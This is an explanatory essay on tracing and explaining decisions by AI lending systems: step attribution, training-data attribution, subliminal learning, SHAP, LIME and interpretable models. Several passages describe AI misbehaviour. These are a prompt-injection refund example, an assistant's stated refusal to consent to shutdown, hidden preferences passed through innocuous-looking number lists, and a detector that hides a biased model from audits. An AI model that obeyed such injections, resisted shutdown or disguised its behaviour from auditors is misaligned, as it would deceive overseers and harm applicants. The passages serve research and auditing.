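Fixed randomness has a flaw of its own. In about one run in ten, D's original draw makes it reverse B. Suppose that B was 1 and D was therefore 0. The original outcome was 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If the investigator draws B again and keeps D's original draw, there are two possibilities:

- B is 1, D reverses it to 0, and the outcome is 0.5.
- B is 0, D reverses it to 1, and the outcome is 0.5.

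The outcome is 0.5 either way, so B's score is zero. Using fresh randomness also gives zero, because the average outcome is still 0.5. But B does affect the result. If the investigator holds D at 0 and changes only B, the outcome is 0.5 when B is 1 and 0 when B is 0. The average is 0.25, so B has a direct effect of 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. Its indirect effect through D happens to cancel this out.

The cancellation is exact only because the two paths have equal weight. With a direct weight of 0.6, B would score −0.10. Mahale kept the equal weights as the worst case for the method. An investigator who had only the score might wrongly clear the step that misread the applicant's salary. With a complete record, the investigator could see that D had reversed B and would know not to trust the zero.

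A step can also score zero because resampling it always gives the same result. This happens to every model step at temperature zero with batch-invariant software, since the model gives the same answer every time. The test is therefore useless in the setup that makes exact replay easy, and the investigator has to substitute a different value by hand.

*CausalFlow* (2026) tests whether a step caused a failure by having a language model propose small corrections to that step and rerunning everything after it. If any correction leads to success, the step counts as responsible. This method works well for finding repairs but is less convincing as proof of a cause, since changing "refuse" to "approve" in the last step would count as a successful correction for any refused application.

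### Shah's search for the point of no return

Shah uses fresh randomness and handles the tie between A and B differently. His example is a customer-service system that receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The system looks up the order, decides to issue the refund, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. A simple reading of the log would identify the tool call as the cause, although the decision came one step earlier.

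Shah's program resamples each step, runs the steps after it many times, and compares how often the result is bad. It then identifies the last step at which resampling still makes a measurable difference. In the refund case, that step is the decision, because resampling later steps no longer prevents the refund.

Mahale applied Shah's rule to 60 runs of the four-step system, and it selected step D every time. Mahale's own method, which selects the step with the largest score when randomness is held fixed, selected step B in 52 runs. In the other eight, D had reversed B, so B scored zero and Mahale's method also selected D.

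The methods give different results because they identify different things. Shah's rule identifies the last moment at which the outcome could still have changed. D has a 10% chance of doing something different, so the outcome isn't settled until D has run. Mahale's method identifies the step whose own value made the most difference, which is usually B. If D always copied B, both methods would identify B.

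For the refused applicant, B is the more useful answer, because the bank can correct a misread bank statement. D may matter more to an engineer who wants to add a final check before the recommendation goes out. Shah's method also has the practical advantage of working with a rented model, because it doesn't need the original random draws. A vendor that reports "the step that caused the refusal" should say which question it answered.

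Neither result shows how deployed systems behave. Shah checked his method on small artificial systems whose causes he had built in, and his demonstrations used mock tools with no real-world effects. Mahale's four steps are a mathematical example. He also published a plan for a test on a live system in a regulated field, but he had no such system available and didn't run the test.

Scoring one step at a time also fails when two errors cause a refusal only in combination. Suppose the system misread the applicant's income and also counted a debt that had already been repaid, and correcting either error would have led to approval. Each error is then scored as 100% responsible, for a total of 200%. Shah handles this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. The method adds the errors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each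 one makes. Here the refusal occurs only when the second error is added. Each error comes second in half of the orders, so each gets half the blame.

In Shah's artificial test of such a case, the method gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45 out of a total of 0.91. This nearly even split is a fair way to divide blame between the teams that built them, but the applicant would learn more from hearing that correcting either error would have been enough.

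## Can an output be traced to the training data behind it?

Rerunning a loan application with a different income tests the effect of that input. To test the training data the same way, a vendor would have to remove some examples, retrain the model and run the application again. This is feasible for a small fine-tuning set of old loan files, but not for the trillions of tokens used to train the underlying language model. Methods that need less computation search the training data for text that matches the output or estimate how much each example contributed to it.

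### Searching for the same words

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US research institute, compares an answer with the complete training data of Ai2's own OLMo models. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMOTRACE*, give the example of an answer about Seattle's Space Needle and the 1962 World's Fair. The tool highlights the phrase and shows training documents that contain exactly the same words. It works in five steps:

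1. Find the longest passages of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. A passage may not run past the end of a sentence.
2. Keep the most distinctive passages, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. Long passages with rare words count as distinctive.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each passage.
4. Merge overlapping passages and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents by the distinctive words they share with the question and the answer.

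The training data contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Ai2 sorted every position in the data alphabetically by the text that starts there, so the software can find a phrase quickly, much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. In a test on 98 conversations, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the documents' relevance on a scale of 0 to 3, giving the top document an average of 1.82 and the top five an average of 1.50.

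Liu and colleagues warn that a document matching the output did not necessarily cause it. The model may have learned the phrase from many other documents or assembled it from parts. The document that mattered may also use different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source of a longer piece of code first once someone had renamed the variables. The loan system's output poses a more basic problem, because its most important word, "refuse", must appear in a huge number of documents.

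The method also requires a searchable copy of all the training data. Ai2 stores its index on 40 terabytes of fast disks, which a large AI company could easily afford. A vendor that rents its model has only the model maker's public summary of the training content, which doesn't let it search the training data for a phrase. Model makers also have a reason not to offer such a search, because it would make copyrighted text and personal data in the training set easier to find.

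### How much would one example change the output?

Influence functions address the causal question directly. They estimate how an output would change if one training example had slightly more weight. According to Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, the idea comes from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. The formula is:

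influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*(*w*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *w*)

- *z* is the training example, and *w* stands for the trained weights.
- *f*(*w*) is the output as a number, such as the logarithm of the probability of "refuse".
- *L*(*z*, *w*) is the loss, which measures the model's error on the example.
- ∇ is the gradient, a list of how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes. The ᵀ means that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, after *H*⁻¹ has adjusted the second list.
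- *H* is the Hessian, a table that describes how the average loss curves as the weights move. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, accounts for how strongly the training data as a whole hold the weights in place.

To predict the effect of removing one of *N* examples, one multiplies its influence by −1/*N*.

Take a model with a single weight, which gives every applicant the same estimate of how much of the loan they will repay. Five past borrowers repaid 100%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 10%. If the loss is half the squared error, training sets the weight to the average, 70. For the borrower who repaid 10%:

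- ∇*f* = 1, because the output is the weight itself
- *H* = 1, the curvature of half the squared error
- ∇*L* = 70 − 10 = 60
- influence = −1 × 1 × 60 = −60
- predicted change after removal = −60 × (−1/5) = +12

The formula predicts an estimate of 82, but retraining on the other four borrowers gives 85. The prediction is too low because the formula extrapolates from a tiny change in weight to a complete removal. With 5,000 borrowers the difference would be negligible.

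For a model with eight billion weights, *H* would have 64 quintillion entries. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation, EK-FAC, that treats the layers of the network as independent and replaces each layer's table with much smaller ones. This let them study models with up to 52 billion weights, though they could search only a fraction of the training data. The formula also assumes that training ended at a single best setting of the weights, but developers usually stop earlier, and many settings may fit equally well. The result therefore describes small changes around the finished model and may not match what retraining would do.

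In one test, an AI assistant had said it did not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training passages merely shared words with that answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the most influential passage came from a science-fiction story in which a crew prepares to leave the computer Hal behind. A search for matching text would probably have missed that passage.

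But influence was spread across many passages. In the answers Grosse and colleagues examined with a 22-billion-weight model, the top 1% of passages accounted for only 12% to 52% of the total positive influence. If an investigator scans ten million passages, the top 1% is 100,000 passages. In the largest model, adding another copy of a passage to the training data would rarely make the whole answer more than about 10% more probable (an influence above 0.1). An accurate reply to the applicant could therefore be a list of 100,000 passages, almost none of which made a noticeable difference.

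### Do the estimates match actual retraining?

Early results for language models were poor. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed badly in most of their tests. They blamed approximation errors, fine-tuning that may not have converged, and the fact that a change in the weights need not produce a matching change in behaviour.

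A method called MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids approximating *H*. It goes backwards through every step of training and calculates how the weight given to each example affected the final output. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it by removing a random 1% of the training examples, retraining, and comparing the model's actual loss with the loss MAGIC had predicted. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters that they fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, where 1 would be perfect. Two leading older methods did no better than guessing.

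Tracing one output with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to share that computation among many outputs. They fine-tuned a small language model on 2,048 passages and checked the predictions against 300 retrained versions. With one backward calculation per output, the correlation was 0.995. It fell to 0.55 when 500 outputs shared 100 calculations, and to 0.39 when they shared 50. A vendor could therefore investigate a few disputed refusals accurately, but not 10,000 applications a day.

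These results depend on fixing the order of the training data and the random starting point. If either changes, the same data produce a different model. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that nobody can attribute this variation to the data, so methods that ignore the order can at best predict what happens on average. MAGIC can explain the particular model that refused the applicant, but only if the vendor can reconstruct the order in which the loan files were used to train it. If training on the same files in a different order would have led to an approval, blaming the refusal on any one file would be misleading.

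MAGIC's predictions also get worse as the share of files removed grows, for example to 20%. So if the vendor suspects a whole group of files, such as all those from a recession, it should retrain without them several times, with the remaining files in a different random order each time, and rerun the application on each retrained model. For a fine-tuning set of a few thousand files, this is better evidence than any estimate.

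The approximations that need less computation still don't reliably predict what deletion would do. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used EK-FAC to estimate which fine-tuning examples most affected whether four models declined to answer unanswerable questions. Retraining the models with those examples deleted or given double weight had weak and inconsistent effects, some in the opposite direction to the prediction. Rewriting the answers in those examples changed the models' behaviour much more than deleting or reweighting them did, and more than rewriting randomly chosen examples. The estimates helped identify useful examples to edit, but this doesn't mean that the original examples had caused the behaviour.

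Other checks are small or give mixed results. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) retrained models from scratch without the top-ranked examples, but for only four outputs. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites the DATE-LM benchmark, on which no method was best at all three tasks: selecting training data, filtering out toxic text and tracing facts.

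### When many documents teach the same thing

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether facts are easy to trace by training small language models with and without the sentences that supported particular facts. For the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both names, and often also sentences that mentioned only the rarer name.

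This had surprisingly little effect. Accuracy on facts with enough support in the data fell from 20.5% to 17.3% for a model trained on Wikipedia, and from 18.8% to 15.1% for one trained on a broader collection. Some answers improved. A model trained without "Warsaw" in its data was less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic, so it could correctly answer "Prague" instead. A model can evidently get a fact right without training on the sentences that state it, perhaps because it has learned which answers are generally likely.

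Sindlinger and colleagues then examined the facts that a model had learned only when trained with the supporting sentences. Even for these facts, at most 35% of the ten passages with the highest influence scores mentioned both names. For the Wikipedia model, two-thirds of the top passages found by one leading method mentioned only one name. Results were better for grammar, where up to 86% of the top ten passages contained the right construction. The models were tiny by current standards, and the team trained each with only one random seed and did not study when the relevant sentences appeared in training.

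Outputs are harder to trace when many documents state the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. A method called TRAK found about 90% of the true sources when one document stated each fact, but less than 10% when 50 documents did. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. An ordinary keyword search did well throughout, because the invented facts contained distinctive names.

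Yu and colleagues found that the relevant evidence was in a few tokens, while standard methods average over the whole document. The usual loss also multiplies each token's gradient by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. If a model has learned a fact well enough to predict the decisive token with 99% probability, that token's gradient shrinks to 1% of its size. Removing this factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

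That is a big improvement, but old loan files are a difficult case for these methods. A model may learn the same lesson about high debts from thousands of similarly worded files, none of which contains an invented name that a keyword search could find.

### Behaviour that no document states

Vendors and model makers usually train a model in several stages, and the methods above cover only some of them. Grosse and colleagues analysed the original training on general text, although the assistant whose answers they studied had also been fine-tuned. Chen and colleagues started from a finished model and attributed only the fine-tuning.

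The effects of reinforcement learning, which trains a model using scores for its own answers, are even harder to trace. If the scores slightly favoured caution, the model might learn to refuse borderline applicants even though no document contained that instruction. A text search can't find a preference that exists only in the scores. An investigator would need the model's attempts, their scores and the scoring rule. OpenAI did once trace a verbal habit of its models to a reward signal.

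### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Sometimes the data do contain the cause, but nobody can see it by reading them. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that one model can pass a preference to another through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

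1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except properly formatted numbers.
4. A "student", normally a copy of the same original model, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

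The student then names cats unusually often. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the filter removed 23% to 38% of the number lists, and each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining lists.

Vo and colleagues extended the experiment to ten generations. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, to prefer owls, then trained fresh copies of the original model on number lists these teachers wrote. The original model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers to questions about animals, while the first students mentioned them in 55.6%. Each generation then wrote the number lists for the next, and the tenth still mentioned owls in 21.1% of answers. The team had chosen two of its three teachers because many of their lists passed the filter, so other teachers might give different results.

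The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it with LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, but it disappeared when they trained every weight. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, the student named wolves in 50.4% of answers under the prompt used in training but in only 12.9% with an empty prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%. Transfer works most consistently when teacher and student come from the same original model, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that later researchers achieved it between different models by using a broader range of questions.

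This fragility is only partly reassuring, because it also makes the preference easy to miss. Without the system prompt, Vo and colleagues' tenth-generation student models never mentioned owls, but measurements inside the network still showed a shift towards the teachers' preference. A vendor that tested its model under one prompt and sold it with another could miss such a trait.

A perfect description of a data set's contents may therefore not reveal why a model behaves as it does. Suppose the vendor in the loan case lacks enough old files and has another model write synthetic ones. If that model was instructed to distrust self-employed people, the vendor could delete every file that mentions self-employment and still pass on some of the bias. An auditor who read every remaining file might find nothing wrong, and would have no phrase to search for. Nobody has shown this for lending, and a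 preference for owls is much simpler than a credit policy.

An investigator would do better to look at where the data came from than at what they contain. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier research that traced the transfer to a few "divergence tokens", where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens. Excluding those tokens from training mostly stopped the transfer. An investigator needs the teacher model and its instructions, as well as the files it wrote, to find them. A vendor that trains on synthetic data should therefore record which model wrote each file and under what system prompt, and keep that model available.

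## Can the key factors in the input be identified?

A refused applicant can check and sometimes change the facts in their own file, whereas they can do little with the vendor's training data. Feature attributions and counterfactual explanations are meant to show which of those facts affected the decision, and both are easy to calculate for a simple scoring model. For a neural network, different methods often give different factors, and the standard methods can mislead people about what would happen if a fact changed. Changing the fact and running the model again is more reliable, but someone first has to decide which fact to test.

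### One refusal, several correct answers

Suppose a bank uses a score with two factors, a recent missed payment (A) and a high card balance (B). Each is 1 if it applies to the applicant and 0 if it doesn't:

risk score = 10 + 30A + 10B + 20AB

The bank refuses anyone who scores 60 or more. The last term adds 20 points only when both factors are present.

| Missed payment | High card balance | Score | Result |
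|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 | Approval |
| Yes | No | 40 | Approval |
| No | Yes | 20 | Approval |
| Yes | Yes | 70 | Refusal |

The applicant has both factors and scores 70. To see what each one contributed, the bank could remove them one at a time. Without the missed payment, the score drops by 50 to 20, and without the high balance, it drops by 30 to 40. These differences add up to 80, but the two factors together raised the score by only 60, from 10 to 70. The sum counts the 20 points for the combination twice, because removing either factor removes them.

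Shapley values, which Shah used to divide blame between two errors, avoid the double counting by averaging over both orders:

- **Missed payment first:** it adds 30 (from 10 to 40), and the balance then adds 30 (from 40 to 70).
- **High balance first:** it adds 10 (from 10 to 20), and the missed payment then adds 50 (from 20 to 70).

The missed payment's share is (30 + 50) / 2 = 40 and the balance's share is (30 + 10) / 2 = 20, for a total of 60.

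There are also two counterfactual explanations. The bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had not missed the payment or if the card balance had been low.

All these answers are correct. The shares of 40 and 20 divide the points, the differences of 50 and 30 measure how far the score would fall, and the counterfactuals identify what would reverse the refusal. The missed payment has the larger share and the larger difference, but the applicant may care more about the card, because they can pay it off and can't undo a missed payment. A US lender that must state its principal reasons could honestly name both.

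Mixing up the answers causes mistakes. Someone who subtracts the balance's share of 20 from 70 would expect a score of 50 after paying off the card, but the score would be 40. If the bank refused everyone who scored 45 or more, that person would wrongly conclude that paying off the card wouldn't change the decision.

### Shapley values and LIME

For a model with *d* features, the Shapley value of feature *j* is:

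φ*ⱼ* = Σ [ |*J*|! (*d* − |*J*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*J* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*J*) ]

- The sum runs over every set *J* of features that leaves out *j*, and |*J*| is the number of features in the set.
- *v*(*J*) is the model's average output when the features in *J* keep the applicant's values and the others take values from a comparison group.
- The second bracket is what *j* adds once the features in *J* are in place.
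- The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the features in *J* come before *j*.

With two features, the first bracket is always ½, which gives the averages above. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) uses this version for SHAP, a popular method that applies Shapley values to machine learning.

*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) shows that only one way of dividing the credit among the features meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the difference between the applicant's result and the average, and an absent feature must get nothing. Features that always contribute equally must get equal shares. If a change to the model makes a feature contribute more, its share must not fall.

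These conditions leave the comparison group open. The worked case compares the applicant with someone who has neither factor. Suppose the bank compares them with all its applicants instead, of whom 20% have missed a payment and 50% have a high balance, independently of each other. The average score is then 23. Knowing only about the missed payment raises the average to 55, and knowing only about the balance raises it to 30. The shares become:

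- missed payment: [(55 − 23) + (70 − 30)] / 2 = 36
- high balance: [(30 − 23) + (70 − 55)] / 2 = 11

The applicant and the model are the same as before, but the balance now gets about half as many points. A vendor that reports Shapley values should therefore name the comparison group.

Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, so the values for real systems are usually estimates. For example, the 21 facts in each of AlMarri and colleagues' borrower files can form about 2.1 million sets.

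LIME, another common method, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes how the software makes altered copies of the applicant's file, runs the model on them, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then finds the weighted sum of a few features that best matches the results. The answer depends on how the copies are weighted, a technical setting that the applicant never sees. In the worked case, if all four possible files get equal weight, LIME gives 40 and 20, the same as the Shapley values. If the file with neither factor gets almost no weight, because it is least like the applicant's, LIME gives nearly 50 and 30.

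### How close is the nearest approval?

Günther and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as the closest input that gets a different decision. Finding it requires a measure of distance, and the data doesn't determine whether €3,000 less debt is a smaller change than six months without a missed payment. Changing one fact may also change another. An applicant who changes jobs to earn more will have a shorter record with their employer, which could lead to a rejection.

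Search programs usually find a nearby input that reverses the decision, but they don't guarantee that it is the nearest. Günther and colleagues prove that this guarantee matters. If the bank knows that the nearest approval requires €4,000 less debt, it knows that any smaller change, by the same measure of distance, would still be refused. Without the guarantee, the applicant learns only that one altered file would be approved. With a complicated model, a file with €4,100 less debt might be refused again.

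The bank can reduce this risk by testing a range of debt levels. "Approval at any debt level between €0 and €8,000, with everything else unchanged" is more useful than a single figure, and it is close to the Court of Justice's suggestion of varying the personal data.

### Different methods, different reasons

People who use these methods at work often get contradictory answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

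Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on tables, text and images. One data set covered US defendants assessed with COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the seven features in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on a German data set with 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. The team also showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, people either followed an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know which to choose.

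Methods can disagree without any of them miscalculating, since 40 and 20 were as correct as 50 and 30. But disagreement lets a bank run several methods and give the applicant the least embarrassing reason. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more. That would give the bank less choice, though two methods can also agree on something misleading.

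Retraining a model can change the reasons too. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found that in 68% of 77 public data sets, retraining from a different random starting point could change the ranking of the most important features. This happens when features are correlated. Income and debt-to-income ratio carry much of the same information, so one version of a model may rely on income and the next on the ratio, and both may predict equally well. Caraker and colleagues prove that, with such features, no method can always reflect the model, stay stable under retraining and rank every feature at the same time.

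Their result concerns overall importance across retrained models, so it does not show that an attribution for version 4.2 of the loan product is wrong. They recommend averaging over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties, which makes sense for a general report on lending. But if that average were used to explain one refusal, it would mostly describe models that never processed the applicant's file.

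### The same shares, but a different result

Two models can give an applicant the same score and the same Shapley values, yet respond differently when the applicant pays off their card. Compare the bank's score with this one:

risk score = 10 + 55A + 35B − 30AB

An applicant with both factors again scores 70. The missed payment's share is (55 + 25) / 2 = 40, and the balance's share is (35 + 5) / 2 = 20, as before. But without the high balance, this model gives a score of 65, which is still a refusal, while the original model gives 40. An applicant who is given only the two shares cannot tell whether paying off the card would help.

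Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this problem for methods that are "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if the features' shares add up to the difference between this output and the average for the comparison group. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each feature's share depends only on its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up how sensitive the output is at each point between a reference input and the real one.

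The theorem also makes two assumptions about the model and the data:

1. The feature can vary over a range, as income does, and the comparison group includes some values well away from the applicant's.
2. The model could be any of a rich family of functions, including ones made of straight pieces with bends between them. Ordinary neural networks qualify.

Suppose someone wants to know whether a higher income would raise or lower the predicted risk, and they have only the attributions. Whatever rule they use to read the answer from the numbers, it satisfies:

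specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If the rule tests for "lower", sensitivity is its guaranteed success rate on models where the risk falls, and specificity is its guaranteed success rate on models where the risk rises. Tossing a coin achieves 50% for both, and no rule based on the attributions can guarantee a better combination.

This is a worst-case result, so the models people actually train may be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks on five tabular data sets, including one on credit approvals, and three image data sets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Simpler methods that consider only small changes to the input sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but nobody could know in advance when they would.

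Despite the theorem, the shares remain a valid way to divide up a score. For linear models, which the theorem doesn't cover, attributions do show what a change would do. Other models can still be tested directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% reliability whether a model is sensitive to any of ten features, provided its output can't change too abruptly. Checking one specified change, such as a paid-off card, takes far fewer runs.

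Günther and colleagues extended this line of work by asking when an explanation allows any certain conclusion about other inputs. If the recipient doesn't know how complicated the model is, SHAP values and ordinary counterfactuals allow no such conclusion, however many the recipient has. Both become informative if the recipient knows the model is simple, such as a decision tree with few levels. So it would help if a vendor reported how stable the result is under small changes to the applicant's file. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can still give engineers useful hints for debugging a model.

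### Hiding a biased model

So far the vendor has been honest. Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest one can make a biased model produce innocent explanations. LIME and SHAP run the model on altered files, and many of these look unlike any real person's, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. A second program can learn to recognise them:

- If the file looks real, use the biased model.
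- If the file looks artificial, use a harmless model.

Slack and colleagues built a model for the German loan data that based its decisions only on sex. After they added the detector, LIME ranked a harmless feature, loan payments as a share of income, as the most important for 91% of test applicants. With a version designed to fool SHAP, sex was no longer the top-ranked feature for 85%. The LIME version made the same decision as the original biased model for every test applicant, and the SHAP version did so for 80%.

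The trick requires deliberate deception, a good enough detector, and an investigator who can only send in files and look at the results. Disguises built to fool LIME failed against SHAP, and *SHLIME* (2025) is one proposed defence. But the trick doesn't change the bank's real decisions, so a model that decides by sex would still treat men and women differently. A supervisor should therefore compare outcomes for real applicants with similar finances, and use its access to the source code if something looks wrong.

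### Which method fits the AI Act best?

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul scored ten common explanation methods against the EU AI Act in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (April 2026). A legal expert on the team first translated each article into properties that an explanation needs. For Article 86, the applicant's right to an explanation, the explanation had to name only factors that matter, omit none that do, stay stable, resist manipulation (which counted half) and be short.

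The team then rated each method from 1 to 5 on each property. ChatGPT-4o drafted the ratings from the research literature, and the three authors revised every one of them. A formula averaged the ratings into scores for faithfulness, robustness and brevity, and then averaged those three. SHAP came first for Article 86 with 0.80 out of 1, ahead of Anchors with 0.68 and RuleSHAP with 0.67. Applying the formula to the published ratings also gives the scores of other methods:

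| Method | What it produces | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | A share for each feature | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | A short rule under which the result rarely changes | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | Rules fitted with the help of SHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | Several counterfactuals | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
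| LIME | A simple formula for similar cases | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also came first for the vendor's instructions and the technical documentation. The ranking stayed the same when the team changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not test different ratings.

The ranking summarises opinions about the methods rather than tests of them on a model. Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove compliance. SHAP's full marks for faithfulness also seem too generous for Article 86. They apply only to exact values, and Bilodeau and colleagues showed that a feature with a share of zero can still affect the output. DiCE loses most of its points because it can return different counterfactuals on different runs. That may not be a serious defect for an applicant, since there can be several ways to get an approval, such as the two in the worked case.

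### What is a factor in forty pages of text?

All these methods need a list of features. A loan form provides one, but the last step of the imagined loan system takes about forty pages of statements, reports and notes as input. A factor there could be a token, a word, a sentence, a fact or a whole document. Software may split "€2,900" into several tokens, and a share assigned to "900" would mean nothing to the applicant. Deleting the word "not" from "has not missed a payment" turns it into a record of a missed payment instead of removing a factor.

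Repetition is another problem. Suppose a late payment appears on three pages, and a single mention is enough to raise the risk score by 30 points. Deleting one mention at a time never changes the score, so the late payment would seem irrelevant. Shapley values split the effect, giving each mention 10 points. To see the full 30-point effect, someone has to notice that the three passages state the same fact and delete them together.

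Krishna and colleagues found that explanation methods disagreed severely when the features were single words. They used a news classifier of an older type than today's language models and compared the 11 words that each method ranked as most important. In most comparisons, fewer than 10% of the words had the same rank. For images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when the features were whole regions (a correlation of 0.90), while two other methods that scored single pixels hardly agreed (0.001). Larger and more meaningful units may therefore improve agreement, although the two image comparisons also used different methods.

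AlMarri and colleagues, who used more recent models, varied whole facts about each borrower, so every factor was something a loan officer would recognise. This works for any application that starts as a form, but not for bank statements, where nobody has listed the facts in advance. The theory doesn't help much either, since Günther and colleagues leave text and language models to future research.

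A vendor can still test a specific suspicion by rerunning the case, as long as it replaces the fact everywhere it appears. If the notes from an early step already contain "net income €2,900", correcting only the bank statement would leave the wrong figure in the notes. A rerun can't reveal a factor that nobody thought of. Attribution methods are useful here because they can suggest candidates, which reruns can then confirm or reject.

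### Should the bank use a model that people can read?

Nobody needs SHAP to explain the two-factor score, because anyone with the formula can work out every result. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions should use models of this kind. An explanation of a complicated model can't match the model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. If the explanation is right in 90% of cases, one person in ten gets a wrong explanation, and no one knows which people those are.

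Rudin's main example is COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS found a list of rules that predicts arrest within two years about equally well on data from Broward County, Florida:

- Aged 18 to 20 and male: predict arrest.
- Otherwise, aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences: predict arrest.
- Otherwise, more than three earlier offences: predict arrest.
- Everyone else: predict no arrest.

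The list treats young men more harshly, and a defendant's lawyer can see and challenge this. The list also leaves less room for clerical errors. If people mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

Rudin is sceptical of counterfactual explanations for complicated models. The smallest change may differ from person to person, and a loan officer who knows something that isn't in the database can't tell how much it should count. She suggests banning complicated models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker version would make companies that introduce a complicated model report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The weaker rule seems easy to justify for credit scoring, because it would cost little and show what the bank gains from the complexity.

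For tabular data, complicated models often perform only slightly better than interpretable ones. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) adds up a separate curve for each feature, so it can explain single predictions exactly, as *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared it with two leading complicated methods, LightGBM and XGBoost, on 40 data sets. The EBM's average AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) was 0.919, against 0.917 for each of the others. Its lead came from the 16 artificial data sets, but all three averaged about 0.91 on the 24 real ones.

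But the choice of readable model can greatly affect accuracy. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression, a standard weighted sum, came close to XGBoost on one data set (0.701 against 0.716 on a combined accuracy measure) but did far worse on another (0.476 against 0.942). *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) found that EBMs beat XGBoost on a collection of regression problems, but that other complicated models beat EBMs. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which tested 16 kinds of readable model on 216 data sets, found that those designed to be as short as possible took much longer to train.

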